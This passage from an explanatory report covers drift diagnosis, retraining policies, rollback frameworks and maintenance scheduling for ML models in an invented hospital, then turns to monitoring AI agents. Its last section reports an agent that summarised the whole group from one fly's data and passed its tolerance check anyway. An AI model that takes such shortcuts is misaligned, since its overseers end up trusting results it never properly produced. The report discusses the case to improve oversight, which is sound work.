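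Many teams retrain by default, but Davis and colleagues point out that retraining on recent cases discards what the existing model had learned, can overfit, and may do no better than recalibration. The risk is greater for small hospitals, which have fewer cases to learn from. If a new scanner makes every score slightly too low, lowering the threshold for "urgent" may recover most of the missed images within a day. Methods exist for picking the most accurate of several updates, but they don't show whether the chosen update is good enough to use. If it isn't, the hospital still has to restrict or suspend the model.

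A hospital that buys its model may have fewer choices because some licences forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain the model. Davis and colleagues cite earlier work in which local drift led to the deactivation of proprietary clinical tools. A buyer should find out before signing which of the eight responses the contract allows.

### Diagnosis before repair

Data corruption, a faulty release, covariate drift and concept drift can all lower accuracy. The hospital can separate them by starting with the quickest checks:

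1. **Are the inputs intact?** Staff compare recent images with older ones for size, missing parts and unusual values, and read the scanner logs. They need no labels for this. If a fault is corrupting the images, they repair the scanner and send the affected images to radiologists.
2. **Did the trouble start with a release?** Staff run the previous version of the model on the same recent images. If it makes clearly fewer mistakes, they roll back. If both versions do equally badly, a rollback will not help.
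3. **Has only the mix of patients changed?** Staff compare error rates within fixed groups, such as patients over 75. If the rate in each group is the same as before, the cause is covariate drift and the model may need no repair. If the model has always been weak on a group that is now larger, the hospital can restrict its use for that group while it collects labels.
4. **Have the right answers changed?** Radiologists label a sample of older images again by today's criteria. If many labels change, the cause is concept drift, and the likely repair is to retrain on new labels.

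Staff should finish the list even if an early check finds something, since a scanner update and a new clinic can arrive in the same week.

Sadeghian and colleagues built a filter that checks inputs for missing values, frozen readings, and averages or spreads far from normal. They found that some healthy readings stay constant for long periods, so each reading needs its own limit for how long it may stay frozen. Random values from the normal range barely change the average or spread, so the filter also compares the size of jumps between successive values. It caught 99.9% of cases affected by blatant corruption, with no false positives, but only 0.5% of those affected by subtle corruption designed to evade it, so a clean result is weak evidence that the inputs are sound.

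Retraining on corrupted data can reduce errors at first but increase them once the data source is fixed. Suppose a scanner update crops every image and raises the number of misses from 2 a day to 10. The hospital retrains the model on cropped images, and misses fall to 6. But the new model has learned to work without the edges, so when a technician repairs the scanner ten days later, misses rise to 8 instead of returning to 2. If the hospital takes another 20 days to notice and replace the model, the retraining has prevented 40 misses and caused 120. Recomputing the monitor's normal ranges from cropped images would make this worse, because the monitor would then flag full images as abnormal.

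Sound data can also be misleading if the model has influenced the outcomes. In the earlier readmission example, a model retrained on the outcomes after follow-up would estimate flagged patients' risk at 20% instead of 40%. It might then stop flagging them, and they would lose the appointments that had lowered their risk. Davis and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### The Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework

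Sadeghian and colleagues turn several of these choices into fixed rules. Their framework retrains only if three conditions, which they call gates, all hold at the same time. The numbers are their default settings.

- **Drift:** a detector such as ADWIN has signalled a change and estimated when it began.
- **Labels:** at least 70% of a 2,700-case training window has labels. The window starts at the estimated change, so the new model learns only from later cases.
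- **Damage:** the current model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. The comparison uses the latest 500 labelled cases and 1,000 cases from before the change.

The earlier period ends 200 cases before the estimated change, because detectors fire late and the cases just before the estimate may already be affected. On a stream with one abrupt change, this gap cut the error in the earlier period's accuracy estimate from 8.1 percentage points to 0.3. On a stream with recurring patterns, the error was 31 points even with the gap, which made the damage gate nearly useless.

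If the detector signals drift but either of the other gates fails, the framework sends an alert and keeps the current model running. It also sends an alert if accuracy falls or the inputs look doubtful without a drift signal. After an alert, the framework can still retrain the model if enough labels arrive while the detector's signal is active.

A retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary release. In the first stage, it handles one case in five until 300 of those cases have labels. In the second, it handles every case until 600 have labels, while the old model runs in the background for comparison. If the labels don't arrive within a time limit, the framework returns to the old model.

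To replace the old model for good, the new one must also win often enough on the cases where only one of the two is right:

z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses) ≥ 1

With 40 wins and 30 losses, z is about 1.2 and the new model passes. The test is lenient, since a new model that is no better than the old one has about a 16% chance of passing. If the new model fails this test without triggering a rollback, the old one stays.

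Any of three findings during the canary release triggers a rollback:

- The new model's accuracy is more than 3 percentage points below the old model's.
- The inputs look corrupted for several checks in a row.
- The new model does worse than always giving the most common answer.

After a rollback, the framework blocks retraining for a time that depends on the cause. If the inputs were corrupted, the block lasts until 200 clean cases arrive in a row or 5,000 cases have passed, whichever comes first, with no exceptions. If the new model was poor, the block lasts up to 1,500 cases, and retraining can resume sooner only if accuracy has collapsed (by 15 points at the default settings), labels are available, the inputs are clean and a minimum time has passed. The separate rules are meant to prevent endless cycles of retraining and rollback while still allowing the framework to repair real drift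 that follows soon after a data fault.

### How long one adaptation takes

All this waiting adds up. With a label delay of 800 cases, one full cycle takes:

max(detection delay, 800 + 0.7 × 2,700) + (800 + 300/0.2) + (800 + 600) = 2,690 + 2,300 + 1,400 = 6,390 cases

The first term is the wait for training labels, provided that detection takes no longer than that wait. The other two terms are the canary stages, which together take 3,700 cases. If the data change again within 6,390 cases, the framework is still adapting to the previous change. Before the experiment, Sadeghian and colleagues wrote down a condition that left out the label delay in both canary stages and gave 4,790 cases.

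In the invented hospital, the cycle is longer. Even if radiologists read the whole routine queue, the latest 2,000 images are always unlabeled. The 70% rule allows these to make up at most 30% of the training window, so the window has to hold at least 6,667 images. The cycle becomes 6,667 + 3,500 + 2,600 = 12,767 images, or nearly 13 days. If radiologists audit only 90 routine images a day, they label about 190 of each day's 1,000 images, and the 70% rule never allows retraining. The hospital would have to require a number of labels instead of a percentage.

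The old model stays in use for most of that cycle. If it is degraded and the new one is healthy, patients suffer about 76 extra misses before the second canary stage starts. The CUSUM alarm described earlier would come after 2.9 days. Second readings from then until the second stage would last about a week and cost 21 units, and they would prevent about 52 of those misses, worth 94 units at the earlier prices. The framework has no protective restriction of this kind, so an organisation should add one.

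The hospital could also shorten the cycle by making the first stage a silent trial, which Yousef and colleagues recommend as the first step when a laboratory adopts an AI tool. The new model would then process every image, so collecting 300 labelled cases would take 300 images instead of 1,500, although a live stage would still have to follow.

### What the experiment found

Sadeghian and colleagues compared the framework with six other policies on 13 streams of data, including electricity prices, forest types, flight delays and insect recordings. Eight streams were real, and the team made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real ones. The six policies were:

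- never responding
- retraining every 2,700 cases
- retraining at every drift signal and deploying the new model at once
- sending alerts only
- retraining at every drift signal, with a canary release
- retraining at a drift signal only if the expected benefit covers the cost

Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its retrainings, alerts and rollbacks. The retraining penalty was measured in prediction errors, so at a cost ratio of 1, one retraining counted as much as one wrong answer.

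The framework did not dominate, although they had expected it to. At a ratio of 1, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every signal had the best average score on every stream. The framework's average rank was 3.65 among the six policies that ignore cost, compared with 1.77 for scheduled retraining, though that difference was not statistically significant. Retraining is almost free at this ratio, so a policy loses little by doing it constantly.

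At higher cost ratios, the framework beat never responding, scheduled retraining and retraining at every signal together on four streams:

| Data stream | Cost of one retraining, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest types | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest types, with gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining costs so little that the precautions aren't worthwhile, and above it, doing nothing is better. All four streams come from just two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the result depended on which cases the canary release happened to send to the new model.

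An organisation can estimate its own ratio of retraining cost to the cost of a miss. At the earlier prices, a degraded week costs the hospital 100 units and adds 56 misses, so a miss costs about 1.8 units. If retraining and retesting the model cost 300 units, the ratio would be about 168, which is inside three of the four ranges. But the ranges are specific to those streams, so the hospital can conclude only that the framework is worth testing on its own data.

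The policy that weighs costs was a stronger rival. It retrains at a drift signal if:

Loss of accuracy per case × expected cases until the next signal ≥ cost of retraining

If accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points and 2,700 cases remain, retraining could prevent 135 errors, so it is worthwhile at any ratio up to 135. This policy did better than the framework on ten streams at a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 1,000, the framework did better on five streams and worse on seven, with one too close to call. The framework's success at that ratio was partly due to the policy's crude forecast, which stopped almost all retraining on two streams.

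The results fit the time condition fairly well. Three streams had changes far enough apart for a full cycle. The framework beat retraining at every signal on two of these at a ratio of 1, and on the third at ratios above about 64. It lost on three of the four streams where changes came too fast, and roughly tied on the other. However, one of the successes became a loss when the team replaced the main experiment's decision tree with a simpler type of model. The condition is useful for ruling the framework out, but meeting it does not guarantee a benefit.

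On flight data with subtle corruption, the framework rolled back models as intended but made far more errors than a policy of retraining at every signal, and it finished 25,819 points behind. The corruption did not cause this deficit, since the framework was 28,735 points behind on the same data without corruption. The team blames the framework's smaller training sets and a decision tree that handled flight numbers badly. The test also favoured retraining because the corruption lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had adapted to it never had to process clean data again.

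Removing the canary release, and with it every rollback, raised the score on 11 of 13 streams at a cost ratio of 1. Adding a canary release to retraining at every signal lowered the score on 11. In both comparisons, the version with the canary lost useful retrainings, partly because it rejected models that would have helped. The trial's 600 labelled cases were also only enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2 to 3 percentage points, and detecting a one-point difference would take between 1,700 and 6,800 cases. The result could reverse at a higher cost ratio, because the versions without a canary retrain more often.

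The team's planned test of the separate holds proved uninformative, but a second test, designed afterwards, gives them some support. In that test, real drift began 500 cases after a period of corruption ended. A single 5,000-case hold was still blocking retraining in all 30 runs, while the framework's hold had ended 146 cases before the drift. Accuracy was 67.0% with the separate holds and 62.5% with the single one. However, the team built the stream to produce this situation, and both versions would have been blocked from retraining if the drift had started 200 cases earlier.

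Few of the settings carry over from one stream to another. Sending 10% of cases to the new model instead of 20% gained 12,384 points on one stream and lost 2,945 on another. An organisation should replay its own past data before adopting any of the defaults.

### What average utility leaves out

The experiment counts every wrong answer equally, and Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could change the ranking. Equal weights would be dangerous for the hospital. Its healthy model makes about 54 errors a day, 52 false alarms and 2 misses, so its accuracy is 94.6%. When the model degrades, misses rise fivefold but accuracy falls only to 93.8%. The damage gate requires a fall of 5 points, so it would not open.

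The canary release would do no better if the hospital applied the default rules to overall accuracy. Only 50 images in 1,000 are urgent, so marking every image as routine gives an accuracy of 95%. The healthy model is less accurate than that, so the third rollback trigger would reject it. Suppose a new model produces 20 fewer false alarms a day than the healthy one but 8 more misses, which means it misses 20% of urgent cases. Its accuracy is 95.8%, and it would probably pass every test, so the hospital would adopt it.

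The hospital can avoid this by judging new models on urgent images separately. The second canary stage includes about 30 urgent images. If the hospital rolls back after four or more misses, it has an 88% chance of stopping a model that misses 20% of them and a 3% chance of rejecting one that misses 4%. For rarer severe errors, the hospital needs another approach, such as testing every new model on a stored set of difficult cases that it must get right.

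Besides averages, the researchers recorded each policy's worst run and its deepest fall in accuracy over 500 cases. These results gave the canary little support. Adding it to retraining at every signal made the deepest fall smaller on only 6 of 13 streams. But these measures also treat all errors alike, so they can't show whether a canary prevents rare disasters.

Stability is another benefit, though it barely affects the score at low cost ratios. On the five streams with added drift or corruption, before the first added event, the framework retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the policy that retrained at every signal. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, since the original data also drifted. Still, retraining less often helps an organisation that has to test and approve each new version.

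### Tying responses to a limit on risk

Drift2Act, the controller that Lamaakal and colleagues propose, starts from the error rate the organisation is willing to accept. It monitors changes in the inputs, in the model's confidence and, once labels arrive, in how well that confidence matches accuracy. It uses these signals to update the probabilities of four situations: no drift, covariate drift, concept drift, and drift in one subgroup. The update works like the dynamic Bayesian network described earlier, with probabilities fitted to artificial examples of drift.

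The controller also requests labels for a random sample of n recent cases and calculates an upper bound on their error rate:

Upper bound = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the chance of error allowed for that check. As in the scheme for repeated tests described earlier, later checks get smaller shares of a fixed total, such as 5%. When the result is unclear, the controller can take more labels without weakening the guarantee.

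If the bound is within the accepted limit, the controller chooses among minor actions: continuing, recalibrating, requesting more labels, or adjusting the model slightly to recent inputs. It picks the one with the highest expected net benefit, given the probabilities of the four situations. If the bound is above the limit, the controller hands cases to people immediately and schedules a rollback, or a retraining if the last rollback was too recent.

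The Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework keeps the old model running until there is enough evidence to replace it, whereas Drift2Act hands cases to people until there is enough evidence that the model is safe. Drift2Act suits a hospital better if the hospital has the staff to handle those cases.

That evidence requires many verified cases, however. Suppose the hospital's true miss rate is 4% and it wants to confirm that the rate is below 8%. With this formula and a total error chance of 5%, even the first check needs about 6,760 verified urgent cases, or 135 days' worth. The formula requires more cases than necessary when errors are rare because it assumes the most variable data possible. The betting method from the previous section would need about 270 cases on average for the same check, or less than six days' worth.

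Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue images from several hospitals, pictures in different artistic styles, and photographs with artificial drift. They set the accepted error rate at 20% and the label delay at 50 steps. These are the results for the tissue images:

| Policy | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
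| Handing over uncertain cases | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapting constantly | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |

On the other two datasets, Drift2Act exceeded the limit for one step and for none, compared with 11 and 8 without the bound.

Two of the table's columns conflict, so these figures should be read with caution. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps after a change until the error rate is within the limit. A controller that never exceeded the limit should therefore have a recovery time of 0 steps, but the table lists 62. The error rate also covers only the cases that the model keeps, so a controller can keep it low by handing most cases to people, and the table doesn't show how many were handed over.

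The guarantee covers only a recent window of labelled cases, so in the hospital it would be at least two days out of date and would not reflect a scanner fault from this morning. Drift2Act's four situations also leave out corrupted data and faulty releases. Drift2Act might therefore treat cropped images as covariate drift and adapt the model to them, the mistake that the Retrain-Alert-Rollback framework is meant to prevent.

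The hospital could combine parts of both designs. When the CUSUM alarm went off, second readings would begin the same day and a technician would check the scanner. The model would not be retrained until the input checks found no problems, and a retrained model would go through a silent stage and a live stage, with misses counted separately. Neither paper tests this combination, so the hospital would have to try it on past data first.

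## Scheduling retraining and other maintenance

An organisation can retrain a model on a calendar (at fixed intervals), on condition (when a measurement such as the error rate passes a limit), or on forecast (when it expects future errors to cost more than a new model would). Engineers have long compared these approaches for maintaining machines, and some of their mathematics also applies to models.

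### The best interval

Suppose that each retrain costs C. A new model has no staleness cost, meaning no extra harm from being out of date, but the daily staleness cost then grows by a each day. After t days it is at a day, which adds up to aT²/2 over an interval of T days. Adding C and dividing by T gives:

Average daily cost = C/T + aT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of retraining over more days but lets staleness build up. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + a/2, equals zero:

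Best interval = √(2C/a)

If a retrain costs the invented hospital 50 units and a is 1, the best interval is 10 days. Retraining and staleness then cost 5 units a day each, or 10 in total. (At the 300 units assumed in the previous section, the interval would be about 24 days.)

A rough estimate of a is usually good enough. If a is 4 rather than the assumed 1, keeping the 10-day interval costs 25 units a day, only a quarter more than the 20 units a day at the best interval of 5 days. To estimate a, the hospital can run stored older versions of the model on this month's labelled images and measure how errors increase with the version's age.

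Release delay can matter more than the retraining interval. If d days pass between the end of the training data and the release, every model is already d days stale when it is released, which adds a × d to the daily cost whatever the interval. The staged release in the previous section took nearly 13 days. With a = 1, that adds almost 13 units a day, more than the total daily cost of the 10-day schedule.

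The formula is a special case of a rule from renewal theory, which studies processes that start over after each replacement. *Leaf It to Renewal* (Koutas and Straub, 2025) calculates the long-run cost of maintenance as the expected cost of a cycle divided by its expected length. Averaging the daily costs of each cycle would be wrong. If one retrain lasts 5 days and the next lasts 20, and each costs 50 units, the true cost is 100/25 = 4 units a day, but averaging the two daily costs, 10 and 2.5, gives 6.25.

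Their forecast-based method predicts how long a part will last and uses that to compare acting now with waiting one more step. It did about as well as optimised rules in simulations and on a standard engine dataset, and was less prone to overfitting. It assumes that failures are obvious when they happen and that replacement is instant and perfect, but a degraded model may show no sign of failure, and retraining takes time and is imperfect.

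### Sudden changes and hidden faults

After sudden drift, a model's age no longer indicates how outdated it is. If the hospital revises its criteria for urgency, a week-old model becomes as outdated as a year-old one. Retraining the day before the revision doesn't help, and retraining the day after may not help much, because few labels will follow the new criteria by then.

Suppose such changes occur at random, about once every 100 days, and each costs 14 units a day until the next retrain. The best fixed schedule is to retrain about every 29 days, which costs 3.6 units a day. Retraining only when a CUSUM alarm sounds, 2.9 days after each change, would cost about 0.9 units a day. That assumes the new model works immediately and false alarms are negligible.

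The hospital can instead retrain when the total staleness cost since the last retrain reaches C. This rule works in both cases and doesn't require an estimate of a. With steady growth, the total reaches C when aT²/2 = C, which gives the best interval. After a sudden change that costs 14 units a day, it reaches C in 3.6 days. But the hospital has to measure staleness as it builds up, so it needs prompt labels and an estimate of how well a new model would perform.

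The interval formula also helps schedule checks for hidden faults. Suppose the alarm software has a 10% chance of failing within a year and, as calculated earlier, is worth 1.3 units a week. The expected daily loss from an undetected failure then grows by about 0.00005 units with each day since the last test. If a test takes staff time worth 0.1 units, the hospital should test the software about every 61 days.

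### Acting on a belief about the model

A Markov decision process describes a series of decisions in which each action affects later choices. It lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward or cost of each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Value iteration solves a small problem of this kind by repeating one calculation until the values stop changing:

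Value of a state = highest value, over all actions, of (immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

The hospital can't see whether its model is healthy. In a partially observed Markov decision process, the policy therefore acts on a belief, which is the probability of each state given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it each week, as in the dynamic Bayesian network described earlier. With two states the belief is a single number, and the policy typically becomes a threshold:

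Retrain if P(degraded) ≥ threshold

Suppose a healthy model has a 2% chance of degrading each week, a degraded week costs 100 units, and a retrain costs 300 and always restores the model. If the hospital observes nothing, the probability of degradation reaches 33% after 20 weeks. Another week without retraining would then cost 33 units on average, more than the long-run average of 31.9 per week, so the hospital should retrain.

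When there is nothing to observe, the threshold on belief therefore amounts to a schedule set in advance. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) proves a general version of this result for cases where the controller sees the system's state only at a restart and the expected cost never falls with waiting. The best waiting time can depend on the state observed at the last restart, and under a further condition, a worse state there never justifies a longer wait.

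Suppose the hospital has the weekly alarm from earlier sections, which fires in 80% of degraded weeks and 10% of healthy ones. Retraining after every alarm would cost 36.8 units a week, more than the calendar schedule, because about 85% of the retrains would replace a healthy model. Waiting for two alarms in a row lowers the cost to 13.3 units. After a run of silent weeks, the second alarm raises the probability of degradation from about 17% to about 65%, so this rule is close to retraining when that probability reaches 60%. If the false alarm rate were 20%, the rule would cost 19.7 units a week, still less than the calendar schedule. However, a screening drive that set off alarms two weeks in a row would cause an unnecessary retrain.

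To calculate the best threshold, the hospital needs the chance of degradation, the alarm's two rates, the costs, and the effect of retraining. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) describes the same order for industrial equipment, estimating the model's parameters before calculating the policy. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) compares policies in a simulation of a software replica of a physical system. A policy with access to the true state performed best, followed by the belief-based policy and then simpler rules.

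*A Stitch in Time* (Liebman, Zavesky and Stone, 2018) applied these ideas to retraining by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy that maximises future reward. At each step, the program received a 10% sample of new data and chose to retrain the model from scratch, adapt it or keep it. The program gained 10 points for each case the model handled correctly and lost 5 for each training sample. Adapting needed half as many samples as retraining. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counted about half as much as an immediate one.

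The study tested the method on artificial data, song preferences and AT&T customer-service chats, over 30 steps each. The method earned more than seven alternatives, including never retraining, always retraining and two drift detectors. But none of the seven retrained at a tuned fixed interval, and most of the tests required the model only to track averages, such as the tempo of popular songs. The study therefore supports planning ahead, but it does not show whether planning beats a good fixed schedule.

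### Weighing staleness against the cost of retraining

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, a cost-aware retraining algorithm that estimates staleness from the old model's errors on recent labelled data. It gives more weight to errors on cases similar to users' current queries. If flat prices change but customers ask only about mansions, a housing model may not need retraining. CARA also subtracts the errors expected without drift, since retraining on unchanged data wouldn't remove them.

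CARA has three versions. One retrains when current staleness passes a limit, another when accumulated staleness does, and the third at a fixed interval. The user states the cost of retraining in prediction errors, and the algorithm tunes the limit or interval on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis made 100 batches from each real dataset and used 25 for tuning. The table shows how far each policy's cost exceeded that of the best schedule chosen with hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

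| Policy | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, current staleness | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, accumulated staleness | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, tuned calendar | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retraining | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Retraining when ADWIN signals drift | 286% | 86% | 74% |

The tuned calendar matched the other versions on flight delays, but on electricity prices it did worse than never retraining. This comparison uses costs based on CARA's own estimate of staleness, which favours policies that rely on that estimate. The calendar's accuracy on electricity prices was 70%, compared with 68% for the version based on current staleness, though the calendar retrained about three times as often. The tie on flight delays held with a random forest but not with logistic regression, where the calendar's excess cost was 31%, compared with 12% for the version based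 on current staleness.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, criticise CARA for assuming that the data hardly change and the task stays equally difficult. Their method, UPF, forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of models not yet trained. It fits a simple regression to a small table of past models' performance on later data, using each model's training date, the test date, the gap between them and measures of drift as inputs. It then compares the 95th percentile of total future cost between retraining now and keeping the current model. This makes the choice cautious when the forecast is uncertain.

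They also give a quick test of whether retraining is worth considering:

Best number of retrains ≤ H − √(α/L)

H is the number of periods ahead, α is the cost of a retrain divided by the cost of getting every case in one period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of newer data can change the error rate. With H = 10, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, α is above the limit of 0.5, so the organisation should not retrain. The test is lenient, because a single retrain in this example could save at most 0.3 (five percentage points for six periods), which makes retraining pointless whenever α is above 0.3.

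UPF had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the flight delay dataset. UPF's advantage over the next best method was 18% on wildlife photographs, 8% on one artificial dataset and 5% on electricity prices, but below 0.5% on the other three. On electricity prices with a low retraining cost (α = 0.1), UPF's overall cost was 2.24, compared with 2.54 for the tuned calendar schedule and 1.93 for the best schedule in hindsight.

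With a high retraining cost (α = 0.9), UPF had a cost of 2.69 and CARA 2.78. But the paper lists 2.68 for the hindsight schedule, even though neither it nor CARA ever retrained. Two policies that never retrain should have the same cost on the same data, so the figures probably come from different runs, and UPF's small lead over CARA at this setting may be noise.

### A calendar against two triggers

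*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found more support for calendar-based retraining. The preprint reports 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network traffic and loan applications. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model took effect only after a delay. The table shows average accuracy on the artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrains.

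| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error rate above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN signal | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The calendar schedule's lead under abrupt and gradual drift was statistically significant, but its deficit against the threshold rule under recurring drift was not (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple tests). The calendar schedule also had the highest average on the two real datasets, though there were only three versions of each dataset's stream.

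The threshold rule lost mainly because it used 66% to 77% of its retrains before any drift occurred. Much of this was due to its threshold, a 27% error rate over the latest 200 cases, which was close to the normal rate of 23.8%. Chance alone moves a 200-case average by about 3 percentage points, so a model that hadn't drifted would exceed the threshold about a seventh of the time. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual drift. The experiment therefore shows that scheduled retraining beats a poorly set trigger, but not that it beats triggers in general.

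When a new model took 520 cases to arrive, the threshold rule's accuracy after abrupt drift unexpectedly rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delay blocked some early retrains and saved them for later. The same delay disrupted the calendar policy with 20 retrains, which was due to retrain every 500 cases and had to skip every other scheduled retrain. The hospital would have the same problem if it scheduled retraining every 10 days but each release took 13 days. It would end up retraining every 20 days, which would cost 12.5 units a day before the cost of the delay, while planning to retrain every 13 days would cost 10.3.

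Dasari also tested models that learned from each labelled case as it arrived. With these models, none of the 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically important difference, even when one of the policies was never to retrain. The result is for a simple linear model whose labels arrive immediately. In the hospital, such a model would also start learning from corrupted images right away, and staff would have to find a way to test a model that keeps changing.

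### When retraining repairs only part of the problem

Imperfect retraining can make the best interval shorter or longer. If each retrain removes only a share r of the accumulated staleness, the average daily cost becomes C/T + aT(1/r − 1/2). With r = 80%, C = 50 and a = 1, the best interval falls from 10 days to about 8, and the cost rises from 10 to 12.2 units a day. If retraining removes all the staleness but one retrain in ten releases a bad model that causes 100 units of harm before a rollback, the effective cost of a retrain rises to 60 and the best interval to 11 days.

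Retraining can also improve one component and harm the whole system. *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* (Wang and Machida, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that estimates distances from camera images and a second model that uses the estimates to locate cars. A new version of the first model lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the second model's score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62. The new version was more accurate within 10 metres but less accurate beyond 20 metres, and most of the cars were far away. In a text classifier, a better first model lowered final accuracy from 92.4% to 92.1%. The new versions differed in training objective or design rather than in the age of their data, so the experiments don't show how often routine retraining harms the whole system in this way.

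They then model a system of two components, an upstream model and a downstream model that uses its output, as a semi-Markov process. The process has four states because each model can be good enough or not. The system counts as available whenever the downstream model is good enough. The next state depends only on the current one, but the time spent in each state can follow any distribution. An ordinary continuous-time Markov chain would require each waiting time to be exponential, so the expected time left in a retrain would be the same no matter how long it had already run.

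One analysis compares two policies for retraining an upstream model. Under the progressive policy, staff retrain it as soon as it falls below standard, even if the downstream model still works. Under the conservative policy, they wait until the downstream model fails. In the base case, upstream retraining has a 25% chance of breaking a working downstream model. All the rates in the analysis are assumptions.

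The progressive policy usually gives higher availability, the share of time the system works, while the conservative policy gives higher continuity, defined here as the average time from one failure to the next. Solving the model with the published rates gives an availability of about 78% and a continuity of about 48 time units for the progressive policy, compared with about 75% and about 53 time units for the conservative one.

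The conflict looks larger than it is because continuity is defined using the time between failures, which includes the outage. Repairing the downstream model faster lowers continuity, even though the system runs for just as long between outages. Excluding outages, the system runs for about 37 time units at a stretch under the progressive policy and 40 under the conservative one. The progressive policy still causes more interruptions, but its disadvantage is smaller by this measure.

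Wang and Machida recommend the conservative policy when upstream retraining has only about a 10% chance of leaving the downstream model working, or when successful downstream retraining is rare (a rate near 0.06 in their model, about half the base value). Otherwise, they suggest the progressive policy for tasks such as predicting equipment faults, where long-run performance matters most, and the conservative one for patient care, where interruptions matter more. The cut-offs depend on the assumed rates. At the published values, the progressive policy already loses its advantage in availability when the chance of leaving the downstream model working falls below about 25%. An organisation should measure this chance by testing each new component inside the complete system before release.

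### When a plain calendar is enough

Retraining on a fixed schedule is hard to improve on when a model goes stale at a steady rate, because a trigger based on measurements would fire at about the same time and could also fire by mistake. A fixed schedule also works well when retraining is cheap. If a retrain cost the hospital only 5 units, retraining every two weeks would cost 3.5 units a week and retraining after every alarm would cost 2.8. Saving 0.7 units a week might not cover the work of running the alarm. A fixed schedule also lets staff plan labelling and testing in advance.

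Timing matters more when retraining is expensive and changes are rare or irregular. Even then, a signal-based rule is worthwhile only if its signal is reliable, and an organisation should compare it with a tuned calendar on its own past data. Dasari suggests adding extra retrains after drift signals to a basic schedule but didn't test this. In the hospital's case, where each retrain costs 300 units, following the calendar costs more than twice as much as waiting for two alarms in a row. The hospital should use the alarm rule and keep a slow calendar as a backstop for gradual decline that the alarm might miss.

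## Monitoring and stopping general-purpose assistants and agents

Alarms and retraining schedules both need someone who can tell whether an answer was right, as a radiologist can with an answer about an X-ray. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write about almost anything, and most of their answers have no agreed correct version to compare them with. Agents are even harder to check. An agent is a language model connected to tools that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, such as running code, editing files or sending messages.

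Suppose the invented hospital adds an agent that books follow-up scans. For each patient, it reads the radiologist's report, finds a free slot, cancels any clashing appointment, books the scan and sends a letter. With 200 patients a day, the agent performs 1,000 actions. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 5% of bookings contain an error. For tasks that took 50 actions, the figure would be about 40%. A second reading can still find something the X-ray model missed, because the image stays in a queue, but the agent sends a wrong letter before anyone has looked at it.

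### Failures that the result does not show

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that got the right answer by the wrong method. A computational biology laboratory asked it to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result fell within tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. On another recording, the same method could give a badly wrong number.

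Reviewing an agent's steps takes time. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

*The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI (a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups), found that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the records organisations need for monitoring. Where records exist, software can help people read them. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its AgentRx framework was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at finding the step where a run failed than methods that only prompt a language model.

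Average success rates also leave out much of what an operator needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measurements in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still works when a tool fails or a user rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
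- **Safety:** how often it breaks set limits, and how much harm follows.

Across 15 models released over 24 months and tested on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

If an agent completes a task with probability p, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistent failure is easier to manage than occasional failure because the operator can learn not to give the agent that task.

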